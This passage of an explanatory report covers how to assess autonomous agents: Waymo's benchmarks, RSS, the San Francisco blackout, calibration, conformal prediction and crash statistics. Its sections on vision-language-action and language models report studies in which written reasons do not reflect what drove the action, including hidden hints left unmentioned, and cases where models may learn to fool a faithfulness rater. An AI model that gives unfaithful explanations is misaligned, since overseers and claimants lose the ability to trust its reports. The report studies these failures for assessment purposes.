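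Next, the staff check that the scenarios can distinguish good drivers from mediocre ones. An emergency that every driver would survive, or that none could, doesn't help with this. They run the reference driver with several response times and test statistically whether the slower versions fail more often. If the slower versions don't, the staff add scenarios to that group.

Finally, Waymo runs its software and the reference driver through the same simulated scenarios. It counts collisions, and separately counts those likely to cause serious injury. A collision counts as serious if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 10% for an adult pedestrian, or 1.5% for a child. The software must do at least as well as the reference driver on both counts in each of 35 groups of related scenarios, and also overall for vehicles and overall for pedestrians and cyclists, so strong results with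 cars can't offset weak results with cyclists. The software passed this test, which used more than 13,000 scenarios.

A pass shows how well the car reacts to an emergency but leaves an important ability, anticipation, largely untested. The reference driver inherits the Waymo car's behaviour up to the start of the emergency, including its speed. If the car approaches a row of parked vans too fast, the reference driver starts from the same speed, and both may hit a child who runs out. The car would then match its benchmark even though a careful driver would have avoided the collision by slowing down earlier.

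ReD, a newer model from Waymo (2026), may help with this. It simulates how a driver revises beliefs about what others intend and chooses a manoeuvre while still uncertain. According to the company, it can also model how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. The underlying theory, active inference, comes from neuroscience, and *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) tested a model of this kind in three very different scenarios. That is a reasonable start, but a model meant to judge anticipation across a whole city would need checking against human behaviour in many more scenarios.

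### Replaying fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo have also tried the method on real crashes. For *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, they reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from in and around Chandler between 2008 and 2017, and replaced the drivers one at a time with Waymo's software in simulation. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the car from behind, much as in the original crash.

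The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because many of the drivers in these crashes were impaired, according to the police, and a sober human would probably have avoided a good share of the crashes too. A comparison with an alert driver is more informative. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares Waymo's software with NIEON, a model of such a driver, in the 16 cases where the Waymo car had to respond to an emergency and had some chance of avoiding a collision. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%.

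A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance, and all 16 come from one suburban area. The study supports the view that Waymo's software reacts about as well as an always-alert human, perhaps better. Waymo built the software, the reference driver and the simulator, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

### Simpler benchmarks in regulation

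UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, uses a simpler reference driver that takes a fixed time to respond. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) discusses the UN model under the headings "careful" and "competent", where a careful driver is one who perceives a risk in time.

Scanlon and colleagues object that no single response time suits every emergency. People brake harder when the danger is more urgent, and it's often unclear when the clock should start. If a car drifts slowly towards the next lane, a driver in that lane might reasonably react at the first wobble or only when the car reaches the line. These criticisms seem right, but a fixed time is useful to a regulator because anyone can check the calculation, whereas a model with adjustable settings requires trusting whoever adjusts them.

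Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, does not imitate a human at all. It sets limits intended to keep a car out of situations in which a collision is unavoidable. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}$$

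or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car takes time $\rho$ to respond and might accelerate at rate *a* until it does. It then brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\text{lead}}$.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the half second it takes to respond, so it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is roughly a two-second gap.

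The formula already assumes that the rear car speeds up at the worst moment and brakes half as hard as the car in front. But it guarantees safety only if the car measures speeds and distances correctly and the assumed limits hold. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², it needs 59 metres. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the rear car needs about 65 metres, far more than 40.

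The following distance that RSS requires also depends on the values chosen for the formula. If a maker assumed that front cars never brake harder than 6 m/s², its car could follow at 32 metres and still satisfy the formula. A regulator who used RSS as a test would have to set the values, and would still need separate evidence that the car's sensors measure the gap accurately.

### Situations the scenarios leave out

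Any list of test scenarios is incomplete. Germany's TÜV Association, which represents technical inspection bodies, recently tried a different approach by sending a research car through real Berlin traffic, All About Industries reports. A drive like this can include events that nobody planned, but it may well include no emergencies.

Kusano and colleagues measured the gaps in their own library of test scenarios. During test drives, safety drivers sometimes took over, and Waymo simulated what would have happened if they had not. The researchers reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the car was responding to someone else. The library did not cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the staff had not anticipated.

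Waymo added the missing scenarios, and Kusano and colleagues take the result as evidence that the library already covered most of what the cars encountered. But a quarter is a large share to miss. I would be more reassured if the share fell with each round of test driving, and a gate could require the share to drop below a stated level before the safety driver leaves.

More scenarios of the same kind would still leave some abilities untested. Waymo's collision tests deliberately exclude sensor failures, which the company examines by other means, so a pass is little evidence of a car's fallback ability. The tests involve other road users doing something surprising, so they would not naturally include a flooded road. They also don't test whether a car can follow a police officer's signals or recognise that it has left its operating domain. An assessor could make these gaps easy to see by listing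 the abilities a car needs and marking which scenarios test each one.

### Training to the test

A developer who knows the scenarios in advance can tune a car to pass them. At a motor show in 2025, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) offered a symbolic "Autonomous Driver Licence" to cars that completed a route through the region. TUM promised entrants comprehensive data on the entire route to make it easier to take part (*The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving*), and said the inspection company DEKRA would test the cars beforehand (TUM, 2025). These arrangements are sensible for a safe demonstration, but a car that completes a route its makers have studied may do worse on other roads.

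Waymo has a milder version of the problem. It keeps its set of scenarios stable so that it can compare software releases, and its engineers can also use them to test individual changes during development. Both uses are reasonable, but over time engineers may keep changes that happen to suit these 13,000 scenarios, and the score could rise faster than the car's ability to handle new emergencies.

Mcity's Driving Intelligence Test guards against this by changing how the surrounding traffic behaves on every lap. Testers can also keep some scenarios secret and use them only in the final test before deployment. A benefits authority could do the same with claims that the developers have never seen. Testers need to replace the secret cases regularly, because a developer who fails and tries again learns a little about them each time.

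### Whether to believe the simulator

Most of these results come from simulation, so they are only as reliable as the simulator. For Mcity's simulator, Liu and colleagues adjusted how often the simulated human drivers stop paying attention until their crashes matched Michigan's records. The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the records, but this agreement shows only that the adjustment worked. To show that the simulator can predict crashes, they would need to test it on a city whose records they had not used.

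Autoware also received the exact position of every road user instead of detecting them with its cameras and other sensors. The estimate of three crashes per thousand miles therefore assumes perfect perception, and Autoware could crash more often with real sensors.

Waymo puts more effort into perception. Many of its scenarios replay sensor data that its cars recorded on a test track, and others use simulated data that imitates the noise of real sensors. The simulator also slows each part of the software to match its slower running times on the road. When Kusano and colleagues ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision scores rarely changed by more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator's results are consistent, but not that they are accurate.

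The more demanding check compares simulation with reality. Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software and a safety driver at the wheel, using soft dummies as pedestrians and cyclists. It requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most scenarios, the simulated car must also be at least as far along its path as the real one at any given moment, which generally means it has not braked earlier. Errors in the simulator should then make Waymo's software look less safe than it is.

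This is good evidence, but it covers only a small part of the test. Waymo can't safely stage crashes with real vehicles, so the comparison omits conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the scenarios. Comparing totals can also hide errors. If the simulator predicted ten collisions and the track produced eight, the result would satisfy Waymo's rule even if all eight happened in scenarios where the simulator had predicted none. An outside assessor could ask for the simulator's prediction for each scenario before the track test and then count how many were right.

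## Can an agent's own confidence and explanations count as evidence?

Road tests and simulations measure what an agent does, but many agents also produce information about themselves. Software that decides benefits claims can attach a confidence score to each decision, and some driving software writes out a reason before it moves the car. This information could be useful, because software that reliably flagged its own mistakes could safely handle most claims alone even if it made a fair number of errors. But the software also produces the confidence score or written reason, and either can be wrong even when the decision is right.

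### Calibration and abstention

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the claims a benefits program decides with 90% confidence, it should get about 90% right. In symbols,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

An assessor can check whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy by sorting past decisions into bands by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of correct decisions. A good overall match can still hide overconfidence about one group. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 claims with 90% confidence, 900 from employees and 100 from self-employed people. If it gets 93% of the employees' claims right but only 63% of the others, it is right in exactly 900 cases and looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is badly overconfident about the self-employed.

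Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that the program will abstain on the right claims. Suppose it decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. If it reports 95% confidence on every claim, it is calibrated, but the scores can't be used to choose which claims to hand to a caseworker. That requires lower confidence on the claims it gets wrong.

If the 2,000 least certain claims contain four fifths of the errors, handing them over leaves the program with 100 errors in 8,000 decisions. Its error rate falls from 5% to 1.25%, and its coverage, the share of claims it decides itself, falls to 80%. If the scores were no better than chance, the 2,000 claims would contain only about 100 errors, and the error rate would stay at 5%.

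Those 2,000 claims still need correct decisions, and they are the hard ones. If caseworkers get 10% of them wrong, that adds 200 errors, bringing the total to 300, down from 500. If overworked caseworkers get 20% wrong, the total is back at 500. A gate should therefore set its threshold for the program and the caseworkers together.

Developers who build such a program on a language model can't assume that it will abstain when it should. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This rate varies widely even among leading models, so being able to answer hard questions evidently doesn't ensure that a model will decline the ones that are too hard for it.

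However, a low rate is not enough to recommend a model. A model that answers 20 questions in 100 correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines 76 has a rate of 5%. Many authorities would prefer one that gets 80 right and 10 wrong and declines 10, even though its rate is 50%. An assessor also needs to know the coverage, and should measure both on benefit claims, since a model may be more or less cautious with them than with general knowledge.

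### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Confidence scores are least reliable when an agent meets something unlike its training data. An image classifier trained to recognize only cars, cyclists and pedestrians has to divide its confidence among those three, so it may label a loose horse "cyclist" with 95% confidence. Engineers therefore often add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, usually called out-of-distribution detection.

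One simple kind of detector compares a new input with the training examples. The software turns each image or claim into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), that summarises its features, and the detector finds the distance to the nearest training example:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert f(x) - f(x_i) \rVert$$

If the distance exceeds a limit, the agent switches to its fallback. Engineers often set this limit so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

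Unfamiliar cases are rare, so most alarms may still be false. Suppose 10 claims in 10,000 are of a kind the program has never seen, and the detector catches nine of them. It also flags about 500 ordinary claims, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. Caseworkers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking carefully. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more of the unusual claims.

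A detector of this kind can't catch mistakes on inputs that look normal. The file of the claimant whose adult son had moved out, according to the tenancy agreement she attached, looks ordinary. The program has to detect the contradiction in it, and measuring the file's distance from past claims may not help. An assessor would have to test the detector on kinds of cases that its developers had not used to tune it, and separately test the program for mistakes on ordinary cases.

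### Conformal prediction for robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns rough confidence scores into a guarantee about how often an agent will be right. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their system, a language model proposes several next actions and scores each one, and the robot discards the unlikely ones. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

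The method determines how low a score must be before the robot can discard an action. The researchers first collect *n* example situations in which people have marked the correct action. For each situation, they calculate how far the model's score for the correct action fell short of 1:

$$s_i = 1 - \text{score}(\text{correct action}_i)$$

They sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ as the limit, where ε is the error rate they will accept. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose shortfall is within the limit.

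With 99 examples and an accepted error rate of 10%, the limit is the 90th smallest shortfall. If that is 0.7, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.3. Suppose a customer asks a delivery robot to leave a parcel by the side door, but the house has two side doors. The model scores the left door 0.48, the right door 0.41 and the front step 0.06. The robot keeps both side doors and asks the customer which one she meant.

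The actions the robot keeps will include the correct one in at least 90% of situations, even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. Poor scores only make the robot keep more actions and ask for help more often. This makes conformal prediction much better evidence than a raw confidence score, but the guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the calibration examples and the person who answers chooses correctly. A robot calibrated in a quiet suburb, for example, has no guarantee in a city centre.

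The 90% is also an average. If a tenth of deliveries happen at night, the robot could keep the correct action in 95% of daytime deliveries but only 45% of night-time ones and still meet the guarantee. An assessor can ask for separate calibration for day and night, though each group needs its own examples. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, which matters a great deal once a company runs thousands of robots.

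### A robot that checks its own certificate

An agent can also check its condition against limits that people have written down, as Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018). A regulator certifies a robot at one moment, but afterwards its parts wear out and its surroundings change. Many of these changes are harmless, so recalling the robot after each one would be wasteful. Under their proposal, the robot would keep checking whether it is still within the bounds of its certification, and act to stay safe if it is not.

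The robot needs two descriptions for this. The "self model" lists the robot's components and how each should behave. If a sensor that should send 20 updates a second sends only 10, the robot can conclude that the sensor is faulty. A sensor that sends wrong data at the right rate is harder to catch. The "safety model" contains the assumptions and limits in the safety case, and small programs called runtime monitors compare them with what is happening.

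In the paper's example, a drone must report its flight status to the ground at least once a second. The self model defines the antenna as working only if it can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor concludes that the drone can't send its status and has broken the rule. The drone's decision-making software then looks for a remedy. It may find that the antenna has lost only its ability to receive, in which case the drone can still comply. If nothing works, the drone makes an emergency landing.

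The example also shows how easily such a check can go wrong. By definition, a broken antenna means that sending *or* receiving has failed, so the monitor was wrong to infer that the drone could not send. The software corrects the mistake here, but the opposite mistake could keep an unfit drone in the air.

Fisher and colleagues proposed a framework but did not test it on a robot. Its main advantage is that a monitor is much simpler than the whole system, so engineers have a better chance of proving mathematically that it works. But at first they would have to write the monitors by hand from long, informal safety cases, and a monitor can only check assumptions that someone has written down. If a robotaxi's safety case never mentioned standing water, the car would pass its own check even when it reached a flooded road.

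### The San Francisco power cut

Each of these methods ends with the agent stopping or asking for help when it is unsure. On December 20, 2025, many self-driving cars asked for help at once after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the first hours passed without notable problems. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above usual, answers slowed and some cars sat waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

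Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

Even so, some of the delays were serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers, like the cars, had to wait for human help. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent much of the time on hold, in one case for most of a 53-minute call.

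Each request may have been sensible on its own. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. But this time hundreds of cars became uncertain for the same reason at the same time. According to Waymo's *Advice not control*, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. Suppose, with invented figures, that each assistant can answer one request a minute. If every car sends one request an hour, the assistants can handle the resulting 50 a minute. But if 800 cars in a blackout each send one every five minutes, those cars alone send 160 a minute, and the assistants can answer only 70.

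A test that gives a car one difficult junction at a time would not reveal this. An assessor could instead simulate a city-wide power cut, an earthquake or a failed phone network, and measure how long cars wait for an answer. The assessor should also check what a car does when no answer comes, since waiting in a junction is a poor fallback. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman calls for proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake, and Cummings calls for federal rules that require backup remote assistance. SFMTA wants companies' emergency duties to grow with their fleets.

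Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. This should shorten the queue, but the cars will also decide more often without human help at traffic lights that have lost power. To tell whether that is safe, an assessor would need to know how often remote assistants had disagreed with a car's plan. If they nearly always confirmed it, most requests caused delay without adding much safety.

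Companies don't make it easy to find out how often remote assistants step in. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered questions from Senator Ed Markey disclosed this. Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

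### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some newer driving software uses a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, writes what it will do and why, and then outputs a path for the car. *ORION* (2025) credits one such model with "surprising interpretability" because the path followed the written reasoning in the paper's simulated examples.

An explanation can match an action without having influenced it. The image of a pedestrian might cause the model to write "slow down for the pedestrian" and, separately, to brake. The explanation and the action would usually agree, but they could differ in an unusual situation, which is when the assessor most needs to know why the car acted. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the decision. To test this, they have to change the reasons and see whether the action changes too.

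In a 2025 experiment, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning, camera images and text about the car's situation, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). The models could still plan well without the reasoning or even the images, but they planned worse without the text. Song and colleagues proposed that the reasoning was a by-product of planning and not a cause of it. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to plan well without writing reasons, but not whether a model that does write reasons uses them to plan.

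Manalu and colleagues tested this directly on four finished models. They kept the images fixed, edited the text a model had written and let it plan again. "Nudge left due to the stopped truck", for example, became "nudge right". Since any change of wording might shift the path a little, they also paraphrased the original reason and subtracted the shift that this caused:

$$\Delta = D(\text{path}_{\text{edited}}, \text{path}_{\text{original}}) - D(\text{path}_{\text{paraphrased}}, \text{path}_{\text{original}})$$

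Here *D* is the average distance between two paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives results for three of the models on the same set of recorded drives. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 are both from the chipmaker Nvidia.

| Model | Path went left or right as stated | Shift from changing the stated decision | Shift from deleting the text | Shift from blanking the cameras |
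|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes | 0.64 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's path usually matched the decision in its text, and did so in 187 of 202 scenes from another collection. But deleting the text moved the path more than changing the decision in it, so the presence of some text seems to affect the path more than the text's meaning does. Alpamayo-1.5 shows nearly the opposite pattern. Changing its stated decision had a clear effect, about a fifth as large as blanking the cameras, but its path matched the stated decision less than half the time.

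The low match for the Alpamayo models may be partly due to the measure, which is based only on whether the path ends to the left or right. A car that nudges right around a lorry on a left-hand bend will still end up on the left. Even so, an assessor could not use a written "left" or "right" from these models to predict where the car would go.

Other experiments also show that a model's reasons can match its actions without influencing them, but the results for Alpamayo-1.5 conflict. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tested models in a driving simulator and found that ORION's reasons closely matched its actions without causing them, while Alpamayo-1.5's reasons matched poorly but did affect its actions. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene. The paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either its images or a record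 of the car's recent motion, and the reasons had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5. The studies used different scenes and edits, and an average shift of about half a metre may be substantial on one measure and negligible on another. Until researchers agree on a test, a developer could choose whichever one makes its model look faithful.

If someone edits a driving model's stated reason to "the path is clear" while a pedestrian is in plain view, the car should still brake. A weak response to edited reasons is therefore no evidence that the car is unsafe, but it makes the stated reasons poor evidence of why the car acted.

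Manalu and colleagues also left the text alone and used image-editing software to remove the object that the model had given as its reason. The model's new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but its path didn't always match them. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites work on Alpamayo-R1 that found the reverse. Small changes to the image altered the car's actions, in some cases enough to cause a collision, while the model's stated reasons stayed the same.

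The software's design partly explains this. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, so the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. Developers have a practical reason to build models this way, since writing out long reasoning is too slow for a car that must react at once.

Language models that don't drive have a similar problem. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A model that handled benefits claims this way might refuse one because of a stray remark in the file and give a different, plausible reason. Zaman and Srivastava replied in July 2026 that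 a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Their reply weakens the conclusion that the reasoning was false, but a claimant who wants to appeal still needs to know about the remark.

### Should written reasons count?

A faithful explanation could expose a dangerous fault before anyone was hurt, even if the car had passed a test of its behaviour. Such a test covers only the situations in it, and a car can do the right thing for a bad reason. If it stops at a crossing only because the car in front stopped, it may hit someone when it gets there first. The argument for counting only behaviour is that a pedestrian is hurt by what a car does, whatever its software writes. Mcity's tests already treat the car as a black box, and driving examiners pass people without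 asking why they acted as they did, which people are often mistaken about. Ignoring explanations also avoids the danger that a fluent one will persuade an assessor.

Others would count an agent's reasons as evidence once developers have shown them to be faithful. According to the survey, reasoning should constrain, guide or verify the action. *Seeing Is Not Steering* checks each stated fact against the scene and traces any resulting intervention back to the statement that caused it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking, while the car drives, that its path matches its text. This check could catch a car that writes "stop" and keeps going, but not one whose text and path agree but are both wrong.

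Developers can also train a model to give faithful reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training that rewards a driving model for accurate paths and for reasons that a second model, Pinocchio, rates as faithful. The driving model may learn to write reasons that Pinocchio rates highly whether or not they are faithful, so an assessor should use a different test from the one in training and repeat it after each software update. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so written reasons may also become less useful as models improve.

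An agent's explanations can be evidence against it even before anyone has shown that they reflect how it makes decisions. If a self-driving car repeatedly describes the road as clear when there is a cyclist ahead, either its perception or its reporting is faulty, and its makers need to find out which. A sensible explanation is much weaker evidence in the agent's favor, because a model can produce one without using it to make the decision.

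Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations added to a black-box model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that such an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and readers can't tell which cases those are. She recommends that developers build models whose actual workings people can follow.

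Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used. People can read and challenge such rules, though being readable doesn't make them fair.

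Her argument is strongest for the benefits program, because the program's inputs are mostly facts of this kind, the rules already exist in writing, and the authority may have a legal duty to give reasons. An authority that prefers a black box should have to show that an interpretable program performs clearly worse on the same claims. A language model could still help by extracting dates and amounts from letters, as long as the claimant can see and correct them.

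The argument is harder to apply to a robotaxi, which has to recognise a child from millions of pixels. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with known examples, but a whole driving system that people can read this way is still far off. For now, it is more realistic to keep the rules layer explicit and test the car's perception separately.

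## How much operating experience shows that an agent is reliable?

If tests and written reasons don't show whether an agent is reliable, a regulator will want to know how it has done in real use. But a good record can be too short to show much. Suppose a robotaxi drives 50,000 miles and nobody is hurt. To judge that record, the regulator has to work out how dangerous the car could be and still have a fair chance of driving that far without hurting anyone.

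### The rule of three

Suppose the car has a chance *r* of an injury crash in each mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without an injury crash is then

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

Statisticians commonly rule out a rate if it would produce so good a record less than 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-rn} = 0.05$ gives $rn = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3, so the highest rate that remains plausible is

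$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a car drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its crash rate of 3 divided by 50,000, or 60 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers on comparable streets at 3.77, so the trial rules out only cars that are at least about 16 times as dangerous as human drivers. A car four times as dangerous would complete the trial without an injury crash nearly half the time.

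To show that its rate is no higher than 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the car would need to drive about 0.8 million miles without one. Crashes that cause serious injuries are rarer, at 0.21 per million miles, so showing that the car matches humans on those would take about 14 million miles without one. For deaths, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, used the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that the car would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

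Waymo's fleet has since driven 271 million miles without a human driver, so covering such distances is now feasible. But the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. If there is one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

A clean record of this length is also hard for a good car to achieve. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would manage it only 5% of the time, and one with half the human death rate only 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a better car must drive to have a good chance of proving that it is better:

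$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H - \lambda}\right)^2$$

Here *H* is the human rate and λ is the car's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the car an 80% chance of passing. If the car causes 20% fewer deaths than humans, the test requires 11 billion miles. If it causes 5% fewer, the test requires 215 billion, because a smaller gap is much harder to detect. Very large improvements can be detected in far fewer miles, which is why Waymo can already make strong claims about injuries.

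### Updates, new places and clusters

The rule of three assumes that the car's crash rate stays the same and that crashes happen independently, but neither is quite true of a robotaxi fleet.

Companies keep changing the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each release as a sudden change in the risk that an insurer covers. The strictest rule would reset the count of clean miles to zero after every update. That is too harsh for a minor fix, but a regulator who carries all the old miles forward is assuming that the update introduced no new fault.

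Moving to a new city raises a similar problem. Insurers usually estimate the risk in one place by combining its own record with the average elsewhere:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{own record} + (1 - Z) \times \text{average}$$

The weight *Z* grows towards 1 as the place builds up experience. Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and found weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so even the best-documented city got less than half of its estimate from its own record. Combining the cities predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately. Jang also tried to predict the risk in new cities, such as Boston, from how closely their roads and traffic resemble those of existing ones. However, Jang calculated that it would take about twelve cities to detect whether this learned measure of similarity helps.

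Crashes can also come in clusters, as the stoppages did in San Francisco's power cut. Suppose a fleet averages 10 injury crashes per million miles. If they happen independently, the fleet has a 5% chance of driving 300,000 miles without one. But if they come ten at a time, say because a faulty map causes ten cars to crash on the same day, such days average one per million miles, and the chance of driving 300,000 miles without an injury crash rises to 74%. A trial has to include many different days and conditions, because extra miles on the same dry afternoon add little evidence.

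### Near misses, simulation and prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety through road driving alone and need other methods too. Simulation is the obvious choice because a test like Mcity's can produce rare dangers far more often than real traffic does.

Near misses are another useful source of evidence because they are far more common than crashes. Researchers can estimate crash risk from them using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. They record how close each encounter came to a collision, for example as the number of seconds left before impact if nobody changed course. They then fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to zero seconds to estimate how often a collision would happen.

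Suppose, with invented figures, that in a million miles a car has 200 encounters with less than a second to spare, 100 with less than 0.9 seconds and 50 with less than 0.8. If the number keeps halving with each tenth of a second down to zero, about 0.2 encounters per million miles will end in a crash. But nobody has observed whether the halving continues that far. If the number fell by 40% at each step instead of half, the estimate would be 1.2 crashes per million miles, six times as many.

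*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used this approach to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from data that self-driving cars recorded. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used Waymo's sensor data. Its estimates were reasonably precise overall, but some of the severe near misses, which are the closest to real crashes, fell outside the predicted range. A car's own data will also leave out near misses with anyone its sensors failed to detect, so an assessor would want some data from roadside cameras or other vehicles.

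An assessor may also have good reasons to trust the car before it drives a single mile on public roads, such as a mathematical proof that its emergency stop works. Bayesian statistics can combine such reasons with road experience. The danger is that the assessor has to express prior beliefs as a complete set of probabilities, and may build in more optimism than the evidence supports. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the car's death rate is at or below an engineering target ε, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. If the car then drives *n* miles without a death, the probability that its true rate is no higher than *p* is at least

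$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Suppose *p* is the human death rate, the target is a hundredth of that, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the target. By this formula, 69 million miles without a death are enough to make the assessor 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts out only 50% confident, it takes about 273 million miles, almost the same as under the rule of three.

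The two 95% figures mean different things. Under the rule of three, a car worse than the limit would have had at least a 95% chance of recording a failure. The Bayesian figure is the probability that this car is within the limit, which is what a regulator wants to know, but it is only as reliable as the starting 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that starting figure on how often similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be safe, but driverless cars don't yet have much of a history.

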